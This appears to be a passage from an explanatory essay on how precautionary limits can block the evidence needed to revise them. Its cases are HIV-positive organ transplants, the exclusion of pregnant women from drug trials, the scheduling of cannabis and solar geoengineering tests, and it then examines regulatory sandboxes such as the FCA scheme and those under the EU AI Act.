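The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) sets out such duties. Precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures, and authorities should weigh the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Authorities should also review the measures as new data arrive and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. This is a much better design than a permanent ban because the limit is provisional and someone can be made answerable for the research.

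But the communication is guidance, and it sets no general deadline or budget for that research. It says measures should continue while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and it ties their review mainly to scientific progress rather than a fixed date. A measure that slows that progress therefore delays its own review.

Even a binding duty to follow up can go unfulfilled for years, as happened under the American air pollution law. The law required the EPA to assess the risk that remained after the new controls and to tighten them where necessary. Thirteen years later, according to Goldstein and Carruth, the agency had still not issued the resulting rules. That delay could have left some limits too loose, so weak follow-up does not always favor strictness. Their evidence comes from one American agency, and European authorities may have done better or worse.

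Even a review held on schedule needs new evidence, which can come from laboratory research, from a country that allows the activity, or from an exemption for small trials, such as a regulatory sandbox. If a committee reviewed the ban in the example every five years without any such evidence, it would find the same 30 percent chance of harm and the same expected loss of 2 from full permission. If it could choose only between full permission and the ban, it would be right to renew the ban every time.

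## Four rules that cut off their own evidence

Real limits have also lasted because few people could collect the evidence against them. In the United States, a federal ban kept surgeons from transplanting organs from donors with HIV, drug companies left pregnant women out of trials, and the legal status of cannabis made it hard to study. In Sweden, public opposition stopped a test flight for research on reflecting sunlight. All four limits had serious reasons behind them, and not all have turned out to be too strict.

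### Organs from donors with HIV

Congress banned transplants of organs from people with HIV in 1988, when no treatment could control the virus for long. An infected organ could give its recipient a fatal disease, and according to the *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guidelines for solid organ transplantation*, patients who already had HIV often died soon after a transplant. The ban was reasonable at the time, but it made no exception for research or for recipients who already had HIV, and it stayed in force after combination drug therapy greatly improved the prospects of people with HIV in the mid-1990s.

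Between 2003 and 2009, American researchers followed 150 kidney transplants in recipients with HIV and found high survival rates, according to *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services. But they could not learn whether a donor's HIV made the results worse. One fear was superinfection, in which a person with HIV acquires a second strain, perhaps one that resists their current drugs.

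The first answer came from South Africa, where refusing a transplant was especially dangerous. Until 2009, the health system offered dialysis only to patients waiting for a transplant, and people with HIV were not eligible for one, so they could not get dialysis either. *Evaluating Challenges in Access To Transplantation for Persons with HIV* reports that hospitals were meanwhile discarding nearly a third of available organs. In 2008 the surgeon Elmi Muller began transplanting kidneys from deceased donors with HIV into patients with HIV. A year later, the first four patients all had good kidney function.

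Muller's team later followed 27 patients, of whom 84 percent survived one year and 74 percent survived five. *An Update on Usage of High-Risk Donors in Liver Transplantation* reports rates of 91 and 85 percent for HIV-negative patients at the same center and calls the results similar. The study showed that the transplants could work, but the five-year gap amounts to about three people in a group of 27, so the study could not rule out a moderate disadvantage.

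*HOPE springs eternal* recounts that these results inspired the campaign to reverse the American ban. But *Longitudinal analysis of viral dynamics in HIV+-to-HIV+ HOPE Act kidney-transplant recipients* points out that donors in the United States were more likely to carry drug-resistant strains, so the results did not settle the matter for American patients. The HIV Organ Policy Equity (HOPE) Act of 2013 therefore allowed the transplants only for recipients who already had HIV, and only within approved research.

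A pilot study that began in 2016 followed 75 kidney transplants. Half the recipients of kidneys from donors with HIV had a rejection episode in the first year, compared with 29 percent of the other recipients. The difference was worrying but not statistically significant, and the researchers asked for a larger study instead of stopping.

That study, published in October 2024, enrolled 408 candidates at 26 centers. Of these, 99 received a kidney from a deceased donor with HIV and 99 from one without. The researchers could not assign kidneys at random because a national system allocates them, so every candidate was eligible for both kinds and took whichever became available first. The comparison group included recipients of kidneys from 27 donors whom the system had wrongly classified as having HIV. The researchers considered these recipients an ideal comparison.

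The main outcome combined death, loss of the kidney, serious complications and several kinds of infection or treatment failure. Its adjusted rate was the same in both groups, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The formal test was lenient, since it asked only whether the data could rule out a threefold increase. The separate outcomes HHS lists are more reassuring:

| Outcome | Donor with HIV | Donor without HIV |
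|---|---|---|
| Alive after 1 year | 94% | 95% |
| Alive after 3 years | 85% | 87% |
| Alive with a working transplant after 3 years | 84% | 81% |
| Rejection within 1 year | 13% | 21% |
| Rejection within 3 years | 21% | 24% |

The pilot's high rejection rate did not recur. If officials had ended the research after 75 transplants, they would have made the lender's mistake of trusting a small, unlucky sample. But HIV became detectable again about three times as often in recipients of kidneys from donors with HIV as in the other recipients. The researchers attributed this to missed medication, and all the affected patients regained control of the virus. They found one possible superinfection, which had no clinical consequences.

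Another analysis gives an idea of how much the ban had lengthened waits for a kidney. Candidates in HOPE Act trials had a median estimated wait of 10.3 months, compared with 60.8 months for others.

In November 2024, HHS ended the research requirement for kidneys and livers but kept it for other organs because it had too little evidence about them. The research exemption had covered all solid organs since 2019, but apart from kidneys and livers, surgeons had transplanted only three hearts under it and no other organs. One reason may be that before a hospital could transplant hearts from donors with HIV, it had to complete five heart transplants from donors without HIV into recipients with HIV within four years. The same condition applied to lungs. HHS dropped this condition in December 2024, according to ASCP's *HHS Removes Certain Federal Research Requirements For Organ Transplants* (2024).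 A research exemption can therefore also block the evidence needed to revise a rule if few people can meet its terms.

### Pregnant women in drug trials

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children around 1960. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld approval because the safety evidence was inadequate, which spared most American families. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. It reversed this advice in 1993, but companies and ethics boards continued to exclude pregnant women.

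Keeping pregnant women out of the first trials of a new drug is sensible when nobody has checked its effects on pregnant animals. But thalidomide harmed fetuses in ordinary medical use, and excluding pregnant women from trials does not prevent that kind of harm. Suppose a drug causes a distinctive defect in one exposed fetus in five. A trial with 20 pregnant women would have about a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one case. It would also injure about four children, which is a strong reason to do animal studies first. But without a trial or other monitoring, doctors might prescribe the drug to thousands of pregnant women before anyone noticed the defect.

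Trials are less useful for detecting rare harms. If a drug injures one fetus in a thousand, a trial with 300 women has a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Companies would still need to track pregnancies after approval.

*Update on ICH Guidelines E21 & E22* describes how companies also often withdraw participants who become pregnant during a trial, so drug labels contain little information about pregnancy. Doctors then have to guess at doses as well as risks. The body clears some drugs faster during pregnancy, so women who take the epilepsy drug lamotrigine, for example, often need a higher dose to prevent seizures. Refusing treatment is also risky, because a seizure can harm the fetus.

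The first large trials of the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines also excluded pregnant women, although pregnancy increases the risk of severe COVID-19. When American regulators authorized the vaccines in December 2020, pregnant health workers had almost no trial data to help them decide whether to get vaccinated. Many did, and researchers followed them through registries and medical records. These studies found no increase in miscarriage and showed that vaccination protected against severe disease.

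The exclusion only delayed the evidence, because regulators let pregnant women take the vaccines. But the women who chose vaccination first may have differed from those who waited, a problem that a randomized trial would have avoided. Pfizer started one in pregnant women in 2021, but it enrolled far fewer than planned; few women will accept a placebo once health authorities recommend a vaccine.

Regulators are now trying to change the default. In May 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025). The European Medicines Agency's page on the *ICH E21 guideline on inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding individuals* explains that many of these patients need medicines and that useful labels require robust evidence. The final text is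 due in early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*. The FDA will then issue it as guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow.

### Cannabis in the United States

The Controlled Substances Act put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest category, when it took effect in 1971. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, as JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions* explains. Federal health officials had recommended this placement in 1970 as a temporary measure until they had the results of studies then under way. Their recommendation was defensible, given how little anyone knew about the drug.

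From 1992, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) required adequate, well-controlled studies proving that a drug worked before it would recognize an accepted medical use. Schedule I status made the studies needed to change that status hard to carry out. Researchers needed a special registration, and for about half a century they had only one legal domestic supplier, the University of Mississippi, whose cannabis often differed from what patients were using.

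A company with enough money could still get a cannabis-based medicine approved. In 2018 the FDA approved one containing cannabidiol, a compound from the plant, and the DEA then moved such medicines to Schedule V, the least strict category. But a purified compound is easier to standardize and patent than the plant, so the approval did little for research on cannabis itself.

Other evidence accumulated because states stopped following the federal position. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) notes that forty states have legalized medical cannabis since California began in 1996. In 2023, HHS used a different test of medical use, which counted the experience of doctors in these states and required some credible scientific support. HHS also compared the harms of several drugs and found that cannabis ranked among the lowest on measures such as overdose deaths and emergency visits,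 while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were usually among the highest. It recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III.

These comparisons are limited because different people use each drug and, as DEA acknowledges, the rankings vary between databases. The comparisons also measure harm among existing users, so doctors would still need controlled trials to learn which illnesses cannabis can treat and at what dose.

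In April 2026, acting attorney general Todd Blanche moved FDA-approved cannabis products and state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III, but left other cannabis in Schedule I. He relied on a provision about treaty obligations that lets the attorney general skip the usual scientific findings, although he chose to follow HHS's recommendation for these products. Registered researchers can now use cannabis from state-licensed suppliers without liability, provided the supplier also has a federal registration.

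On September 9, an appeals court refused to block the order while lawsuits against it continue (Becker's Behavioral Health, *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge*). A separate proceeding will determine whether the rest should move too. In October, the judge refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on a watchdog report about how the government classifies drugs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by early November, and the judge's recommendation was still pending (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

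### Outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and some scientists want to know whether people could safely do the same. A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they spread and reacted. The results would have improved the computer models that predict the effects of a larger release. The first flight, scheduled for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment.

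No law prohibited the flight. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organizations, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding its cancellation. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology carried risks of catastrophe. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported that the project's own advisory committee had recommended public engagement in Sweden before any research there. The Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off the flight. SCoPEx never collected its planned data, and the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, says it ended in March 2024.

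Britain has since become a major public funder of such research. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects, five of which include outdoor experiments. In one, which began in Canada in January 2026, researchers pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes plans for the others. Two teams will spray seawater to brighten clouds, though the British team will not start outdoors before 2028. Another team hopes to electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field in the winter of 2027. The last will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container and bring all of it back.

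ARIA requires the effects of each experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before approval, a team must publish an independent assessment of the environmental and legal issues, consult local people and submit its plans to an oversight committee. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision, but ARIA publishes the committee's advice and must explain any departure from it.

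These safeguards also limit what the experiments can reveal. The dust experiment can show how particles age, but not how a plume of them would spread, which SCoPEx was meant to measure. No small test could show how years of releases would change rainfall on another continent. Researchers would have to estimate that from models and volcanic eruptions, and some of ARIA's teams are studying volcanoes for this reason.

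### The objection that research leads to deployment

Opponents mainly worry about what research might lead to. They could accept that a balloon carrying only equipment is harmless and still oppose the flight, because each successful test makes the technology more usable. Research also creates jobs, companies and patents, and the people who depend on them have reason to favor the next step. The prospect of a quick fix may weaken efforts to cut emissions even if nobody ever uses the technology. UC Santa Cruz (2021) gives this last worry as one reason some people reject all such research.

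Recent events give the objection some support. Stardust, a start-up that wants governments as customers, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). Funding for research on reflecting sunlight almost tripled in 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group that opposes the technology. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to direct research toward gaining a strategic edge. A government seeking such an edge might continue despite an unfavorable result.

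ARIA answers that ignorance is also dangerous. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Symes (2026), the program's director, writes that without objective evidence, somebody may deploy these technologies without proper public scrutiny. ARIA does not fund deployment, and it requires its teams to publish their data and let other researchers use their patents for free. These rules weaken the commercial incentive within the program, but they do not bind Stardust or a foreign government.

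Two ARIA-funded studies of how negotiations over deployment might go raise doubts about whether good evidence would guide the decision. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to drive the talks, and that participants often overlooked scientific experts.

The disagreement depends on how likely someone is to deploy the technology even after research shows it to be harmful, and on how large the harm would be. In the previous section's example, an activity gained 10 units if it was safe and lost 30 if it was harmful, with a 30 percent chance of harm. Harmless research that settled the question was worth 7 units, assuming everyone would obey the result. If *k* is the chance that somebody deploys the technology despite a finding of harm, this adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 × *k*, or 9*k*, so the research is worthwhile if *k*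 is below about 78 percent. If the harm were ten times as large, the expected loss would be 90*k*, and *k* would have to be below about 8 percent.

But somebody might deploy the technology without any research. With the larger harm, uninformed deployment loses 83 units on average. If there is a 10 percent chance of it when nobody does the research, the average loss from having no research is 8.3 units, and research is better if *k* is below 17 percent. Any weakening of emissions cuts would lower that threshold.

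Nobody has measured either probability. Funding may have grown because warming has become more alarming, not because early research created momentum. Nobody has deployed the technology on a large scale, so we can't estimate from past cases how often research leads to deployment. The opponents' case is strongest where the same organization runs the tests and would profit from deployment, and weaker where a funder publishes everything and could stop.

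Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, notes that scientists published the first papers on sunlight reflection in the 1960s and still cannot say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. Gruener blames a lack of coordination and presents a plan of 45 research activities that works backward from the decision on whether to use the particles. Such a plan could reduce the pressure to deploy if it stated in advance which results would rule the technology out.

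### Comparing the ways out

The four cases involve different ways of obtaining evidence or changing a limit without it:

| Way out | Example | What it achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from another jurisdiction | South African kidney transplants | Showed that the transplants could work | Doubts about drug resistance in American donors |
| Research exemption | HOPE Act | Controlled comparison, then routine kidney and liver transplants | Almost no data on other organs |
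| Duty to study | ICH draft on pregnancy | A common standard in preparation | No final text before 2028 and no legal force in the US |
| Political decision | Cannabis order of 2026 | Easier supply for researchers | Few answers about medical benefits |

A stricter country can use data from another jurisdiction at no expense and without putting its own people at risk. But it has to wait for somebody else to act, and it may not trust the results. *Donor-derived viral infections* reports that only 6 of 35 European countries allow the use of organs from donors with HIV, despite the South African and American results. People in the other jurisdiction also bear the risk, which was easier to justify in South Africa because the patients had so little to lose.

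A research exemption produces evidence that fits local conditions while keeping the limit in place for everyone else. A regulatory sandbox does something similar for firms. The HOPE Act worked well partly because it did more than grant an exemption. It also set common research standards so that hospitals' results would be comparable, required the health secretary to keep reviewing those results, and allowed the secretary to lift the research requirement without another act of Congress. Even so, the process was slow. Advisers recommended lifting the requirement for all organs in 2021, three years before the secretary lifted it for two organs. By 2024, only 31 of the country's 250 transplant centers were taking part.

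A duty to study is useful when the law already permits the research but nobody has a reason to do it. This is largely true of pregnancy, where a company that excludes pregnant women avoids a possible lawsuit and loses little. A duty can change the company's incentives only if somebody enforces it or pays for the research. A duty would not have helped with organs under the 1988 ban, because the necessary research was illegal.

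A political decision can loosen a limit even when the missing evidence never arrives. This is useful when a rule, like the DEA's old test, demands studies that its own restrictions discourage. But a government can loosen a sound limit in the same way. The risk is smaller if officials can reverse the decision and it makes better evidence easier to gather, as may be the case with the cannabis order.

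SCoPEx had none of these ways out. The advisory committee's request for public engagement could have become one by giving local people a way to approve or refuse the flight. ARIA has since built consultation into its approval process. If a community refuses, the missing data do not make its refusal a mistake, because people may have good reasons to turn down an experiment on their land or in their skies.

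### What these histories leave out

Four cases cannot show how often strict rules are too strict, especially when an author picked them because they blocked evidence. Loosened rules attract attention, and officials mostly loosen rules that look mistaken. Suppose that 30 of 100 strict rules are too strict, and that officials eventually loosen 15 of them and, in error, 2 of the 70 sound ones. A historian who studied only the 17 loosened rules would find that 88 percent had been too strict, although the true share was 30 percent. The historian would also miss the 15 mistaken rules still in force.

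Even among these four, only the kidney research directly compared what the rule had forbidden with what it had allowed. Trials in pregnancy will probably show that some drugs are dangerous, and research on reflecting sunlight may show that nobody should try it.

A fairer study would follow every limit an agency adopted in a given period, whether or not anybody challenged it. Such a study would include Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide for American patients, which a history of loosened rules would leave out.

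## Testing under supervision in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try a product on real customers for a limited time while a regulator supervises. Like the research exemption for organs from donors with HIV, it can produce evidence while the general rule stays in force. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first one in 2016, and by 2020 about 50 countries had followed.

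A sandbox can keep a precautionary rule from perpetuating itself only if the test goes beyond what the rule normally allows and somebody uses the results to reconsider the rule. The FCA, however, created its sandbox mainly to increase competition by helping new products reach the market.

### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) set out the original design. To be admitted, a firm must have researched the rules and risks, and its financial product must be genuinely new, clearly benefit consumers and require a live test. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it counts against an applicant if its product easily fits the existing rules or if the firm could answer its question without live customers.

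Admission to the FCA's sandbox has become harder. The *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records that 50 of the first 146 applicants (34 percent) were accepted and 41 of those went on to test. In 2025, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the acceptance rate was 13 percent, which works out at about a dozen firms.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current process:

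1. FCA staff screen the application within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide.
2. The firm spends about four weeks preparing its test with a case officer.
3. If the test involves a regulated activity and the firm has no license, it applies for a restricted one that covers only the test.
4. The firm tests for about six months, under agreed safeguards.
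5. It sends the FCA a final report within three months of finishing.
6. If it has a restricted license and wants to launch the product, it applies to have the restrictions removed.

Most of the FCA's tools explain or adapt the rules without suspending them. In individual guidance, the FCA explains how it interprets a rule in a firm's case. A restricted license scales the entry requirements to the size of the test and caps the test's volume. In a "no enforcement action" letter, the FCA promises not to discipline the firm over the test. Only a waiver sets a rule aside. The FCA can grant one only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or fail to achieve its purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive legislation. In the first year, it used restricted licenses more than any other tool.

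The firm remains liable to its customers throughout the test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page states that a no-enforcement letter does not limit that liability. Customers can usually take complaints to an ombudsman and claim compensation if the firm fails. A waiver may weaken this protection, because the compensation scheme then covers customers only if the firm has also broken general law, for example through negligence. Every firm must have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first year used its plan because too few customers signed up.

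The firm writes the final report and the FCA reviews it. In the 2015 design, the firm then decides whether to launch its product, and the process ends. No step requires the FCA to decide whether to keep the rule. The FCA uses lessons from the tests in its policy work, but it has no duty to respond to a particular finding. It also keeps firms' proposals confidential, so outsiders may not learn enough to press for a change.

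### What the early tests could show

Some safeguards protect customers while still letting a firm collect evidence. One firm in the first year tested fully automated financial advice. Customers received the algorithm's recommendations immediately, but the firm told them not to act until a qualified adviser had checked the advice and a second message confirmed that it was suitable. The firm could therefore see how often the algorithm was wrong on real cases without letting customers lose money on its mistakes.

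Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the best rates were 5 to 50 percent cheaper than the best alternative. In many tests of this kind, the FCA required firms to guarantee full refunds if money went missing.

Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance had more trouble, because they needed an insurer's license even for a small test and many could not meet the initial requirements. The FCA suggested that they sell policies backed by an established insurer instead. This would show whether customers liked the product, but not whether the entry requirements were too strict for an insurer with a few hundred policies. Similarly, firms that wanted to run trading venues had to hold substantial capital before they could start.

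The requirements may well be right, since an insurer that runs out of money can't pay its customers' claims. But a sandbox that applies them to every test can't provide evidence about whether they are right. The FCA notes that these firms were a very small part of the market.

Private companies can block tests too. Banks refused accounts to several firms in the first year, especially those working with digital currencies or payments. A firm without an account might not qualify for the license it needed to test, even if the FCA wanted the test to go ahead.

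### The effect on firms

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured whether joining the British scheme helped start-ups raise money. The FCA admitted firms in groups about six months apart, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. This comparison covered 56 start-ups between 2014 and mid-2019. Comparing participants with other firms would have been misleading, because the FCA picks promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway.

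They also matched 54 participants with 158 firms that never joined but were similar in age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender.

Both comparisons found that entering the sandbox increased the capital firms raised by about 15 percent. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter increased by about three percentage points, from an average of 6 percent. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry and faded after about two years. Before entry, early and late entrants followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the sandbox caused the difference.

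The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If firms raised money 50 percent more often and their deals were no smaller, total capital should have grown by about 50 percent, not 15 percent. The 15 percent comes from a formula that uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and its result is hard to read as an ordinary percentage because firms raised nothing in most quarters. Cornelli and colleagues also used methods better suited to zeros and still found a positive effect.

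Timing could also explain part of the result. A start-up might apply to the sandbox when it is ready to look for investors, in which case it would have raised more money soon afterwards even without being admitted. Matching doesn't remove this problem, and it can't account for the quality of a firm's product, which the FCA tries to select for.

The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and filed more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to non-participants. If firms that never joined benefited too, comparing participants with them would understate the sandbox's total effect.

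The FCA's own figures are weaker evidence. *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that firms in the FCA's wider innovation program received licenses about 40 percent faster than usual, and that about 80 percent of firms that had tested successfully in the sandbox were still operating. Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar firms that got no help, though the FCA said it would collect more data to make such comparisons possible.

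### Why success does not show that a rule was wrong

A firm can raise more money after entering a sandbox even if every rule is right. Cornelli and colleagues attribute the increase in funding to better-informed investors and lower costs of dealing with regulation. The increase was larger for small and young firms, about which investors know little, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that many firms needed help understanding the rules, which is different from needing looser ones. Faster licensing is also ambiguous, since officials may have understood the applications better or checked them less thoroughly.

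To find out whether a rule is too strict, a regulator has to compare the harm the rule prevents with what it costs. Suppose a rule requires a human adviser to review every automated recommendation. A review costs £50, and a customer who follows unsuitable advice loses £2,000 on average. The rule is then worthwhile only if more than 2.5 percent of recommendations are unsuitable.

Suppose that advisers in a sandbox check 400 recommendations and correct four. At that 1 percent error rate, each review costs £50 and prevents an average loss of £20. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 2.3 percent, and it would have to reach 2.5 percent for the reviews to cover their cost. This is evidence against the rule requiring review, though it covers only mistakes that advisers recognize, and the rate could rise if customers or market conditions changed. The amount of money the firm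 had raised would not help show whether the reviews are worthwhile.

The FCA's automated advice tests could have produced figures like these, because advisers were already checking the output. To use such figures, a regulator would need to record them the same way for every firm and specify in advance what error rate would justify relaxing the rule.

### Whether test results have changed rules

The FCA's evaluations do not identify any rule the FCA changed because of a particular test. The 2019 evaluation lists guidance on digital ledgers and cryptoassets among its policy work, but does not trace it to test results. More recently, Amplifi, a firm that tests clearer ways of presenting financial information, contributed to an FCA consultation and to consumer research. The FCA has also admitted a group of firms working on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, partly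 to inform policy. These examples suggest some influence on new rules, but do not show that a test led the FCA to correct an existing one.

Utah is a possible example because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy both runs a sandbox and studies possible legislation. Under the state's "regulatory mitigation" agreements, a company can get reduced fines or time to fix a violation while it tests a product. In March 2025, Utah enacted H.B. 452, which regulates mental-health chatbots. According to ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), the law requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, prohibits unauthorized data sharing and restricts advertising. It also gives a legal defense to companies that follow detailed policies.

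The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* links the law closely to Utah's AI office and sandbox. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* page credits the office's research and stakeholder engagement, which its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes as a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups. The evidence therefore seems to have come from consultation rather than a company's test. The law also mainly added protections, so it is not an example of a sandbox showing that a limit was too strict.

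Japan relaxed its rules on electric scooters after companies tested the scooters under government exemption schemes. Riders had needed a license and a helmet, as they would for a small motorcycle. The trials began in 2019, first on university campuses and later on public roads. In 2022 parliament created a new category of slow scooter that anyone aged 16 or over can ride without a license, and the change took effect in 2023. The trials may not have been decisive, because the scooter companies had also lobbied for the change, but they let people ride scooters under exemptions from the old rule before parliament voted.

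### Sandboxes in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 connects sandboxes more clearly to rule-making. The Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other countries. The original *Article 57* set a deadline of 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 August 2027.

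A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. The Act treats the two routes differently:

| | In a sandbox (Articles 57 and 58) | Outside a sandbox (Articles 60 and 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Plan agreed with the authority | Plan approved by the authority, usually automatically if it does not reply within 30 days |
| Length | Limited, as set in the plan | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
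| Fines under the Act | None if the firm keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Damage to other people | Firm remains liable | Firm remains liable |
| Protection of participants | Safeguards agreed with the authority | Informed consent, with an exception for some police uses |
| Results | Exit report by the authority | Firm reports serious incidents and final outcomes |

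Article 59 adds a privacy exception that allows a firm in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The firm must meet strict conditions, and its system must serve an important public interest such as health or energy.

A firm that falls short of a requirement in good faith is protected from fines, which makes it easier to find out where the requirement causes problems. But the authority can still suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce, and anyone harmed can still sue under ordinary liability law.

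The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act makes "evidence-based regulatory learning" an aim of the sandboxes. National authorities must submit annual reports on the sandboxes, with lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. These reports give findings an official route to the people who could act on them, which the FCA's original design lacked. However, nobody is obliged to adopt the recommendations.

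The reports may also arrive late. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. A sandbox's first annual report is due a year after it opens, so a country that waits until the deadline to open one will first report in August 2028, eight months after the first of these requirements takes effect. Countries that start earlier could report sooner. Spain began a pilot before the Act required one, chose twelve high-risk systems for it in 2025, and used the work to write guidance for companies.

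Firms also have some control over what others learn. The European Commission can read an individual exit report only if the firm agrees, and the report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree. Firms with disappointing results have less reason to agree, so the published reports could give too favorable a picture. The annual reports should partly correct this, because they must cover incidents as well as successes.

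The 2026 amendments widened the opportunities for testing. The EU's AI Office may now open its own sandbox, mainly for systems built on general-purpose models where the same company or group developed both. Smaller firms get priority. Testing outside sandboxes now extends to high-risk products such as medical devices. Member states can also allow it for cars and aircraft once they have adopted a framework for such tests and notified the Commission.

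### Newer plans in Europe, Britain and the United States

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in general, not just those for AI. The proposal is non-binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Brussels Times reported on 4 December that the member states had reached agreement (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

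The agreed text allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under it, countries should set clear terms for eligibility, liability and exit, and procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analyzing results. If countries recorded their results in the same way, they could combine several small tests of the same rule and get much stronger evidence than any one test would give.

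In Britain, the FCA's sandbox now accepts applications year-round and encourages proposals that involve AI. In October 2025 the government asked for views on an "AI Growth Lab", which would temporarily modify rules in several industries so that companies could test AI products.

The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. The White House science office would run the program and regularly report to Congress on the rules it waived. These reports could help Congress find rules that are too strict, but a ten-year waiver would be closer to a permanent exemption than a test.

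### Unrepresentative volunteers

People who agree to take part in a test may differ from those who use the product later. The FCA warned in 2015 that cautious customers might opt out and distort the results.

Suppose a product harms 10 percent of financially inexperienced customers and 1 percent of everyone else. If a fifth of the public is inexperienced, the overall rate of harm is 2.8 percent. If only a twentieth of the volunteers are inexperienced, the test will show a rate of about 1.5 percent. A regulator can correct for this by recording customers' experience and weighting each group by its share of the public, but only for differences it knows about and measures.

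Partnering with a large firm gives a start-up access to a wider range of customers. In one early sandbox test, a large firm offered its customers a start-up's savings tool, and they saved significantly more than a comparison group of similar customers. The comparison helps show the tool's effect, though the people who chose to use it may have been keener to save.

The FCA also considered testing products on customers who did not know about the test, provided the safeguards were strong enough. This would keep cautious customers in the test, but it would take away their choice about the risk. The AI Act generally requires informed consent for tests outside a sandbox, which rules out this approach there.

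The firms in sandboxes are also unrepresentative. In 2025, 87 percent of applicants to the FCA's sandbox and a related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. A rule that is unnecessary for a closely supervised start-up may still be needed for a bank that sells the same product to millions of people.

### Harms that small tests miss

A cap on customers can leave rare harms undetected, just as a small drug trial can. If 500 customers use a product and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6 percent, because a rate that high would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no cases. At that rate, 6,000 out of a million customers would be harmed. A regulator can reduce this risk by raising the cap in stages, much as some AI developers release models gradually. If 5,000 customers then used the product without harm, the upper limit on the rate of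 harm would drop to about 0.06 percent.

Time limits also restrict the evidence a sandbox can produce. A six-month test can show whether a money transfer arrives, but not whether a pension product leaves people poorer in thirty years. To detect slow harms, the regulator would have to keep following customers after the firm leaves the sandbox.

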